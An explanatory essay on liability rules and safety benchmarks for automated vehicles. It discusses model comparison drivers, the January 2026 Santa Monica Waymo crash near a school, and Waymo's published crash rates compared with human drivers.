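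Some companies' terms make them look less willing to accept responsibility. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz executives told journalists that the company would accept legal responsibility while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was driving. According to Changing Lanes, Mercedes's American subscription terms from 2024 limit the company's liability and send disputes to arbitration. The article presents Waymo as the company that does accept responsibility, but Cowan points out that Waymo's terms also send account holders' injury claims to arbitration. Pedestrians can still go to court, but it is uncertain whether a guest on someone else's booking can.

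The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. The victim still has to claim that the product was defective. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims easier in AI cases.

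Critics, including Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor in 2012, worry that smaller companies could not get insurance. This may be true of city robotaxi services, which few insurers cover. But experts made similar predictions in 1993 about features such as adaptive cruise control, which carmakers went on to sell without any special protection from lawsuits. A better reason to doubt the permit condition as a test of safety is that a rich company can afford the liability if it is wrong about its system, while a small one may hesitate to sign even if its system is good.

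*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) warns that people may drive less carefully around automated vehicles because they expect the machines to adapt. If the company always paid in full, a driver who cut in sharply in front of a robotaxi would have less to lose. Reducing compensation for careless victims would solve most of this problem, and most states already do so in ordinary negligence cases.

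### Britain's insurer-first rule

Parliament chose a different way to spare victims the technical argument. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to show that anybody was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The person in the driver's seat can also claim, which ordinary third-party insurance would not allow. The insurer can then sue whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

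*Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), which describes the bill that preceded the Act, gives faster compensation as the main benefit of keeping these claims within motor insurance. The rule also leaves disputes over the software to insurers, who are better placed to pursue them. An insurer can afford experts, and it may see the same fault in many crashes, which lets it spread the cost of proving a defect. Insurers can limit their liability to a policyholder who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update that the policyholder knew was safety-critical.

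The main risk is that insurers will find it too difficult to recover their payouts from the manufacturer and give up. Motorists would then pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums, and the manufacturer would have less reason to correct them. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because the rule covers only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves, and the full authorisation scheme has not started.

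American states could not simply copy the rule, because British motor policies have no upper limit for injuries, whereas California requires ordinary motorists to carry only $30,000 of cover for each injured person. But California requires $5 million of cover from companies with driverless cars, so the rule might work there for robotaxis.

### One crash under each rule

Smith describes a crash at a rural intersection that shows how these rules differ. A human driver runs a stop sign and hits an automated car, seriously injuring its passengers. A careful human driver in the automated car's position could not have avoided the collision, but a good automated system might have detected that the other car was not slowing down and braked in time.

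Suppose this system did not brake and no arbitration clause applies. The passengers' losses total $2 million, the human driver has $30,000 of insurance and no savings, and a jury that blamed both sides would put 20% of the fault on the automated car.

| Rule | What the court asks about the automated car | What its side pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the company | Did the company develop and run it with reasonable care? | Nothing, if it did |
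| Existing product liability | Would a reasonable alternative design have avoided the crash? | Probably $400,000, or more where one wrongdoer can owe the whole sum |
| Abbott's rule at first | Did it drive worse than a reasonable person? | Nothing, if the maker has proved that the system is safer than people |
| Abbott's rule later | Did it drive worse than a reasonable computer? | Probably $400,000 |
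| Computer driver | Did it drive worse than an attentive, unimpaired person? | Nothing on this claim, but a product claim remains |
| Company always pays | Was the system in control? | $2 million |
| Insurer first | Did it at least partly cause the accident? | $2 million if so, and its insurer can pursue the other driver |

The passengers have a strong reason to blame the automated car because the driver who ran the stop sign cannot pay them. In Britain, that driver's insurer would cover the full loss, and the software's reaction time would matter much less. Smith has argued for much higher compulsory insurance in the United States, which would help them whatever rule applied to the machine.

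If the automated car had run the stop sign instead, nearly every rule in the table would make the company or its insurer pay for a serious injury. The exception is a claim about the company's own conduct, which could still fail if the company had been careful. The other rules would differ in how much it costs to win. For a passenger with a broken wrist and $30,000 of losses, a product claim might cost more to bring than the passenger could recover, while a claim against a computer driver could rest on a photograph of the stop sign and the car's video.

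## Which human driver should the machine be compared with?

Widen and Koopman propose holding a company responsible whenever its system drives worse than a person, so someone must decide which person to compare it with. A school bus driver with a clean record and a teenager driving home drunk are both human drivers, and a system can easily drive better than the teenager but worse than the bus driver.

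### Four candidates

The simplest choice is the average driver. A regulator can compare a fleet's crash rate with the rate for all traffic in the same area. People who want rapid deployment tend to favour this standard, because every mile driven by a better-than-average machine replaces one that a drunk or exhausted person might have driven.

The worst drivers make this standard easy to beat, however. Suppose that sober, attentive people drive 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted people drive the other 10% and have eleven, for an average of two. A machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 25% less often than the average but still more often than the sober, attentive drivers.

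Waymo also uses a stricter comparison called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It models a driver who is never drunk or tired and is always looking at the danger when it appears.

British law and the UN rules compare the machine with a careful and competent driver, the standard Koopman also prefers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety benchmark "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in a report for the UK Department for Transport. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from Britain's law on careless driving. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as driving skill, which is best measured in critical situations. NIEON mostly describes competence in this sense.

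The professional driver is the strictest of the four standards. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) argues for it because robotaxis carry paying passengers, and people judge a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school much more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same. The article treats Koopman's careful driver as much the same standard. The two overlap, but American law is already stricter for professionals, including a lower alcohol limit for people driving commercial vehicles.

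### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

A court can hear evidence about one crash and decide what a careful driver would have done. But an engineer checking thousands of simulated situations needs numbers for when the comparison driver notices a danger, how long they take to react and how hard they brake.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives such numbers. It requires a system to perform at least at the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". An annex describes two mathematical models of a driver for three motorway situations: another car cuts in, a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. The models separate preventable situations, in which the system is expected to avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Driver models for the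 definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

In one of the two models, the driver reacts after a fixed delay. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

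Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car in the next lane, travelling at 70 km/h, starts to move across. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres during the modelled driver's reaction time of 1.15 seconds, by another 4.5 metres while the brakes build up, and by 2.4 metres more before the speeds match. The modelled driver therefore avoids the crash if the initial gap was more than about 16.5 metres. In that case the crash counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too, but a collision from a smaller gap would not show that the system drives worse than a person. If the modelled driver reacted half a second faster, the boundary would fall to about 12.4 metres, so the choice of reaction time largely determines how good the system has to be.

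The other model uses fuzzy logic, which rates a threat from 0 to 1 instead of applying a single cut-off. It predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, up to a comfortable 4 m/s² for a mild threat and 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

### Testing the UN models on real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked how closely the two models resemble competent and careful drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual routes. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events without the volunteer's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended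 in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of events in which braking began while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The fixed-delay model did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash, so its braking figures cover the other 34. It braked later than the human in 27 of these. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. A person reacts faster when a car swerves across, but this model takes 1.15 seconds to respond however fast the other car is coming.

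Because the study included only near-crashes, the human drivers avoided a crash in every event. This distorts the comparison less than it might seem, because only three of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the group was closer to average, or slightly worse, than to careful and competent. A careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, so the model's lateness would be even greater when measured against a careful driver.

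The fuzzy model has the opposite fault of being too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Such a benchmark can classify a crash as preventable when no careful person could have prevented it. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, straightens, and then suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy model may have slowed down at the drift, which a good human driver would have ignored.

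The regulation allows guidance from either model, so a system could look acceptable compared with one and deficient compared with the other in the same event. Olleja and colleagues do not object to model drivers in regulations, but they want both models substantially improved, with some urgency, and tested against real crashes as well as near-crashes.

### How Waymo models a person

NIEON already takes urgency into account. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo judges its system's collision avoidance by comparing it with NIEON's. The modelled person's response time depends on the ramp-up time, roughly the time over which a situation turns from normal into an evident conflict. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

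response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

With an intercept of 0.6 seconds and a slope of 0.7 (figures invented for illustration), the modelled driver responds in 0.74 seconds to a pedestrian who darts out with a ramp-up of 0.2 seconds, and in 1.65 seconds to a car that drifts across the line over 1.5 seconds. Lowering the intercept by 0.2 seconds makes every response 0.2 seconds faster, so the comparison becomes stricter, much as if a quicker person had been chosen from the population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its system is compared with a faster human in those conflicts.

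This describes human reactions better than a fixed reaction time of 1.15 seconds, but it also lets the company being tested decide how quickly the human driver in the comparison reacts. Waymo ties that choice to a minimum level of acceptable risk, but that is also the company's own judgement.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), and called it "a careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance" (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology.

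Their simulated driver constantly predicts what will happen next and prefers futures in which it makes progress, stays in its lane and does not crash. It normally assumes that other drivers will follow the rules. When one doesn't, the mismatch builds up as "surprise", and once this passes a threshold the simulated driver drops its plan and looks for a new one, such as braking or swerving. The researchers gave it human limitations, so it cannot detect small differences in speed at long distances, can consider only a limited number of plans, and needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals.

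Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. They report that it closely reproduced when and how people reacted in earlier studies, mostly in driving simulators. This is a stronger test than any applied to the UN models before Olleja and colleagues examined them.

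It does not quite establish that ReD is careful and competent, though. The researchers aimed to reproduce what people actually do, and the people in those studies may have been no more careful than anyone else. All three situations also involve another vehicle, and none includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. On the other side of the street, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked round its front, between it and a large Chevrolet SUV, and hurried across the road. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb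 with minor injuries.

This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car had probably been breaking the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but a car that left the slower zone at 15 mph could also have reached 17 mph within those 40 feet by accelerating fairly gently. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

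Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presented the crash as evidence in the system's favour. The company wrote that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The blog post gives no reaction times, but if the car and the modelled person both braked at about 7 m/s², the person would have hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later. That is a believable difference in reaction time between a computer and an attentive person. Changing Lanes describes Waymo's claim as almost certainly true but a poor way to reassure the public.

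In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects that the model covers only what happens after the child becomes visible. A careful and competent driver who saw children, a crossing guard and stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time would have slowed down before anyone ran out. In his view, drivers should expect a child to appear between cars there.

Koopman makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that had hit the opening door of a parked vehicle six days earlier. Zoox called the contact "unavoidable". He asks whether a careful driver who had just seen somebody park in a busy street would have slowed down or moved over in the lane.

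Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful. He also acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the Waymo car had adapted to its surroundings. It was travelling 8 mph below the posted limit, which does not fit his description of a robot that drives at the limit until a collision is imminent. The car may have been driving cautiously, or still gathering speed after the turn.

The federal investigations address Koopman's question more than Waymo's. On 28 January NHTSA opened an evaluation of whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), describes double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB later described a queue. Either could hide a child. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars recognise groups of children. The public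 copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but omits the answers.

The NTSB had still not named a probable cause by early September, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report. So there is no official finding on whether the car should have been going more slowly.

### Approach speed and reflexes

Some simple physics shows why the approach speed matters so much. Suppose that a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s². (This is an illustration, and the distances in Santa Monica may have been different.) The car travels at its original speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, then brakes at rate *a* over whatever is left of the distance *d*. If it can't stop in time, it hits the child at

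√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

or at full speed if the reaction time uses up the whole distance.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with a 0.3 s reaction | Impact speed with a 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | about 10 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | about 4 mph | 15 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops about 2 m short | about 8 mph |

A machine with quick reflexes that approaches at 17 mph hits the child at 10 mph instead of 17. But a slow-reacting person who had already slowed to 10 mph would hit the child at 8 mph. With the faster reaction, approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 cuts the impact speed by more than half.

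Waymo's comparison cannot capture this effect, because it puts the modelled human in "this same situation", which presumably means at the same 17 mph. It therefore ignores whether a person would have been driving more slowly or faster. Plenty of parents late for work would have passed that queue at 25 mph, and the robotaxi compares well with them on both speed and reaction time.

Koopman's case would be stronger with a measurement of how fast careful drivers pass a queue like that one at half past eight in the morning. Researchers could collect this with roadside cameras, much as they have collected reaction times, and could use the result in a model driver. Schumann and colleagues have already built on an earlier model that deals with hidden areas of the road, and their simulated driver prefers to keep a safety margin. A modelled driver who slows down near a school would extend that work,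 though somebody would have to decide how much slowing counts as careful.

### Can engineers know in advance what is reasonable?

The main objection to the careful and competent driver standard is that people usually decide what was reasonable only after a crash. Changing Lanes, though somewhat sympathetic to this stricter standard, illustrates the problem with two good professional drivers who pass the same school at different speeds, and nobody thinks either is doing wrong. If one of them hits a child, a court reconstructs the scene and decides which risks that driver should have anticipated. But engineers have to set an automated car's speed months before any crash. If every crash is then taken as proof that the car should have been going more slowly, no system can ever be cleared.

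The article replies that hindsight was hardly needed in Santa Monica, where any experienced driver would have recognised the warning signs at the time. Pilots and doctors also use judgement, and reviewers still assess their decisions against professional standards without treating every bad outcome as a mistake.

Changing Lanes proposes fixed rules for the most obvious hazards, such as school zones during operating hours, active construction sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. Engineers can program such rules, and regulators can test them on a closed track. For everything else, it proposes that companies disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and that regulators commit in advance to not automatically treating a bad outcome as evidence of fault.

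Fixed rules need careful drafting. Santa Monica's 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet before the place where the car hit the girl. A rule based on the hazard, such as a maximum speed for passing stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time, would have worked better.

Rule-writers can't avoid judging how likely a child is to appear by simply requiring that a car always be able to stop if somebody steps out from a hidden spot. In the illustration above, with a 0.3 second reaction, that rule would limit the car to about 14.6 mph, or about 10.5 mph if the hidden spot were 3 metres ahead instead of 5. Since most city streets are lined with parked cars, a robotaxi that followed the rule everywhere would drive slowly all day. The rule is sensible outside a school at 8:30 but excessive on the same street at midnight, when a child is much less likely to appear.

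Changing Lanes also warns that if companies must justify the speed of every car after every serious incident, their explanations may gradually become unofficial rules and then grounds for lawsuits. Companies might respond by keeping their cars out of complicated places, even where the cars would be safer than the human drivers there. Human drivers might also learn to take advantage of very timid robotaxis.

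Another objection is that a demanding standard delays deployment, and people will die in crashes that a merely better-than-average machine would have avoided. Changing Lanes treats this as the hardest objection to dismiss but argues that it would justify any system that beat the average, however badly the system behaved around children. The objection is also weak against fixed rules for schools. Driving 500 feet at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about 14 seconds longer, and a company can add that delay to some morning trips without postponing deployment.

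I disagree with the objection that it is unfair to demand a machine's detailed records after a crash when nobody can demand the same from a person. As Changing Lanes argues, investigators would read a human driver's mind if they could.

### Smith's three comparisons

Smith has suggested a test that does not rely on a single comparison driver. Under this test, an automated system should be at least as safe as a human driver would be in the same manoeuvre, at least as safe as a comparable automated system, and safer than the last system that failed.

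Because the human comparison applies to each manoeuvre, a company could not excuse poor driving near schools by pointing to excellent driving on highways. But the comparison does not settle which human to use, so the dispute between Waymo and Koopman would continue. Comparison with other automated systems matters more as machines improve. If another company's robotaxis routinely slowed to 10 mph beside a queue outside a school, Waymo could hardly defend 17 mph by pointing to the reflexes of an attentive person. But an investigator making this comparison would need to run the other company's software in the same situation or obtain its records from similar ones.

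The requirement to improve on the last failure partly solves the problem of hindsight. Before 23 January 2026, a company might have argued that it had no clear rule for passing a line of stopped cars outside a school. A company whose robotaxi now hits a child in similar circumstances has had notice, and its engineers can use the earlier crash as a minimum standard. But they need the details to do that, and Waymo's answers about how its cars behave in school zones are missing from the public file.

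## Does a better crash record than human drivers settle the matter?

Waymo publishes much more about how often its cars crash than about how they behave near schools. Its newest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

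| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, and they treat the human rates as exact, which they aren't. The bottom row is based on only three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

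Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. The reduction has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

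### Building a human baseline

Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count. Companies must tell NHTSA about any crash in which somebody claims an injury or an airbag deploys, and the car's sensors record what happened. Human drivers' crashes are harder to count because drivers often settle them at the roadside, and NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

Waymo calculates human crash rates from state police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then raises the human injury rate by nearly half to allow for the 32% of injury crashes missing from police reports. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human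 drivers.

The company also adjusts for location, because dense districts have more crashes. If its cars drive a tenth of their miles in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a weight of one tenth in the baseline.

A common mistake is to compare an automated fleet's crash rate with human drivers' crashes per mile instead of their crashed vehicles per mile. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own crashed cars should compare its rate with the 3.3 figure.

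Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took a different approach to unreported crashes. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. They read federal reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

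Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Reading each report required judgement, and Waymo supplied the mileage, but the IIHS reached a similar result without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo's study puts the injury-crash rate of San Francisco's human drivers at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study puts it at 1.27. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's figure gives most weight to the streets its cars use most and includes the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure is almost certainly too low for those streets, but the rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is still 47% lower. The choice of baseline greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage but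 doesn't remove it.

Some of the advantage has nothing to do with driving skill, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Nobody was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

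Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re also compared liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible, for Waymo's cars and human drivers matched by zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. These figures give evidence about fault, which the crash counts leave out.

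### Other companies' records

Only Waymo has published a record that allows a comparison with human drivers. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from those reports alone. For this reason, Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, but this can't show who crashes more often.

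The older evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though neither company had driven much more than a million driverless miles in the data.

For August 2025 to mid-March 2026, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted five injury crashes reported by Zoox and two by the shuttle company May Mobility. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, which stopped the vehicle from steering. Tesla reported no injury crashes after July 2025, but it redacts nearly everything else in its reports.

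Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about automated vehicle crashes. So for now, the evidence that automated vehicles outperform people is about only one company.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

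Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths would be about e^(−*rN*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, this chance must be at most 5%, so *rN* must be at least −ln(0.05), or about 3. The fleet therefore needs about 3/*r* miles, which is 250 million miles for a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation well known in 2016. They used a slightly lower death rate and arrived at 275 million miles, which would have taken a hundred test cars more than twelve years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that a system was only slightly better than people would have taken billions of miles. They warned in their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that developers "cannot simply drive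 their way to safety".

Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, about 100 million of them in the first half of 2026. It drove them with paying passengers, after regulators had already let it operate. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could provide this proof in advance.

The formula for a fleet with no deaths no longer applies to Waymo. In January 2025 a Tesla set off a crash in San Francisco that involved several vehicles, including a Waymo, and killed one person, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers. Understanding AI reported that a motorcyclist died that September after hitting the rear of a Waymo that was pulling into a parking lot and being thrown in front of another car. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison has to include both, because the human figures also include deaths in crashes where the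 driver was not at fault.

The rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is also the wrong benchmark, because Waymo's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

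If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as that, they would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes, so the evidence that they are safer falls just short of the usual 95% standard. Another 15 million miles without a fatal crash would have met the standard, while a third fatal crash would have raised the total distance needed to about 350 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough for one.

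### What a total can hide

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lower total harm is necessary but not enough. In one of their hypotheticals, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because automated cars roll through stop signs. Hardly anyone would call either result acceptable, though total deaths fall in both.

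The examples are deliberately extreme, and the evidence so far shows little sign that Waymo has moved risk from some road users to others. Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. In the newest figures, Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The IIHS found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human one, but that estimate was based on only three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later 86% figure is based on nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

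None of the 11 types is "child at a school bus", however, and a baseline for such a small group would be very hard to build. Most dangerous behaviour also causes no crash, so it doesn't affect the crash rate. For example, a car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Humanoid Liability lists more than 20 occasions on which Austin's school district documented a Waymo breaking the school bus rules.

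The mix of crashes can mislead as well. In 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars may have braked too abruptly in a few of these cases, but they are in 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These crashes make up a large share of Waymo's total because the reduction in other kinds is even larger.

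### The next version and the next city

Waymo's comparison pools every version of its software since it began driverless service. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable for judging past performance, but cars on the road tomorrow may run a version with no driving record.

If an update made serious-injury crashes five times as common, a fleet driving about 17 million miles a month would have roughly one such crash on average in the first month, with a 40% chance of none. The company would notice a general decline in safety much sooner, because it normally has about 11 injury crashes a month and would probably notice a doubling. A fault that rarely causes crashes but makes them severe could go unnoticed for longer.

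Koopman and Widen add that cars with the same software can all fail at once. Apollo Go's robotaxis appeared to do this in Wuhan in April 2026, when they stopped across the city. The usual statistics assume that crashes happen independently, so a long, good record is weak evidence about the risk of many cars failing together.

A record also covers only the places where the cars have driven. Waymo's five areas have little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where 22% of human crashes in the IIHS data took place. Early results from a new city may be nearly useless. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's injury crash rate was 84% lower than human drivers'.

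### Was this crash careless?

Waymo's totals count the Santa Monica crash as one of about 182 injury crashes. The total can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly, and Waymo says fault is a legal question its comparison doesn't address. In Koopman and Widen's terms, a company needs to avoid negligent driving as well as achieve a good average.

The totals can even leave out a crash in which the robotaxi's behaviour was the main issue. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver who swung round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

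Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its comparison excludes freeways and crashes that involve no contact with the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair, because police data also omit human drivers who cause a collision without being hit. But a car that often causes others to crash by stopping in the wrong place could look safer than it is.

### How much of the objection survives

Koopman and Widen wrote when robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, and some of their doubts have weakened since. One doubt concerned what they call a risk subsidy. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average old car even if its automated driving system drives worse than a person. Swiss Re's study tested something close to this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage claims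 and 90% for bodily injury claims, each only two points smaller than in the comparison with all drivers.

They also warned that a fair baseline has to allow for weather, road type, vehicle and driver. In Pennsylvania, for instance, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. But they accepted that a system at least ten times safer could make the smaller corrections unnecessary. Waymo's serious-injury rate is about 19 times lower than the human rate, which meets that threshold, but its injury rate is between five and six times lower.

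The objection about who gets hurt, and how, is as strong as before. A better average crash record doesn't excuse rolling through stop signs. Regulators already treat ordinary products this way, since a carmaker can't refuse to recall a faulty seat belt on the grounds that its cars are safer than most.

### The cost of waiting

The reply to these doubts is that human drivers keep killing people while regulators wait for better evidence. Smith told senators in February that about 100 people die on American roads every day. If California and the other states had suspended Waymo for the first half of 2026 while it resolved every doubt, and human drivers had covered the same 100 million miles, there would have been about 310 more injury crashes at the rates in Waymo's comparison, including about 20 with serious injuries or deaths. In June, Waymo estimated the benefit at one fewer serious crash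 every eight days.

Nobody could have named the victims of that delay. When a robotaxi hits a child, two federal investigations follow, but when the driver is a person who would otherwise have taken a robotaxi, the crash appears only in the ordinary statistics. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained after the IIHS study that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human toll (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He has a point, because a regulator's decision to ban a safer system also gets people hurt.

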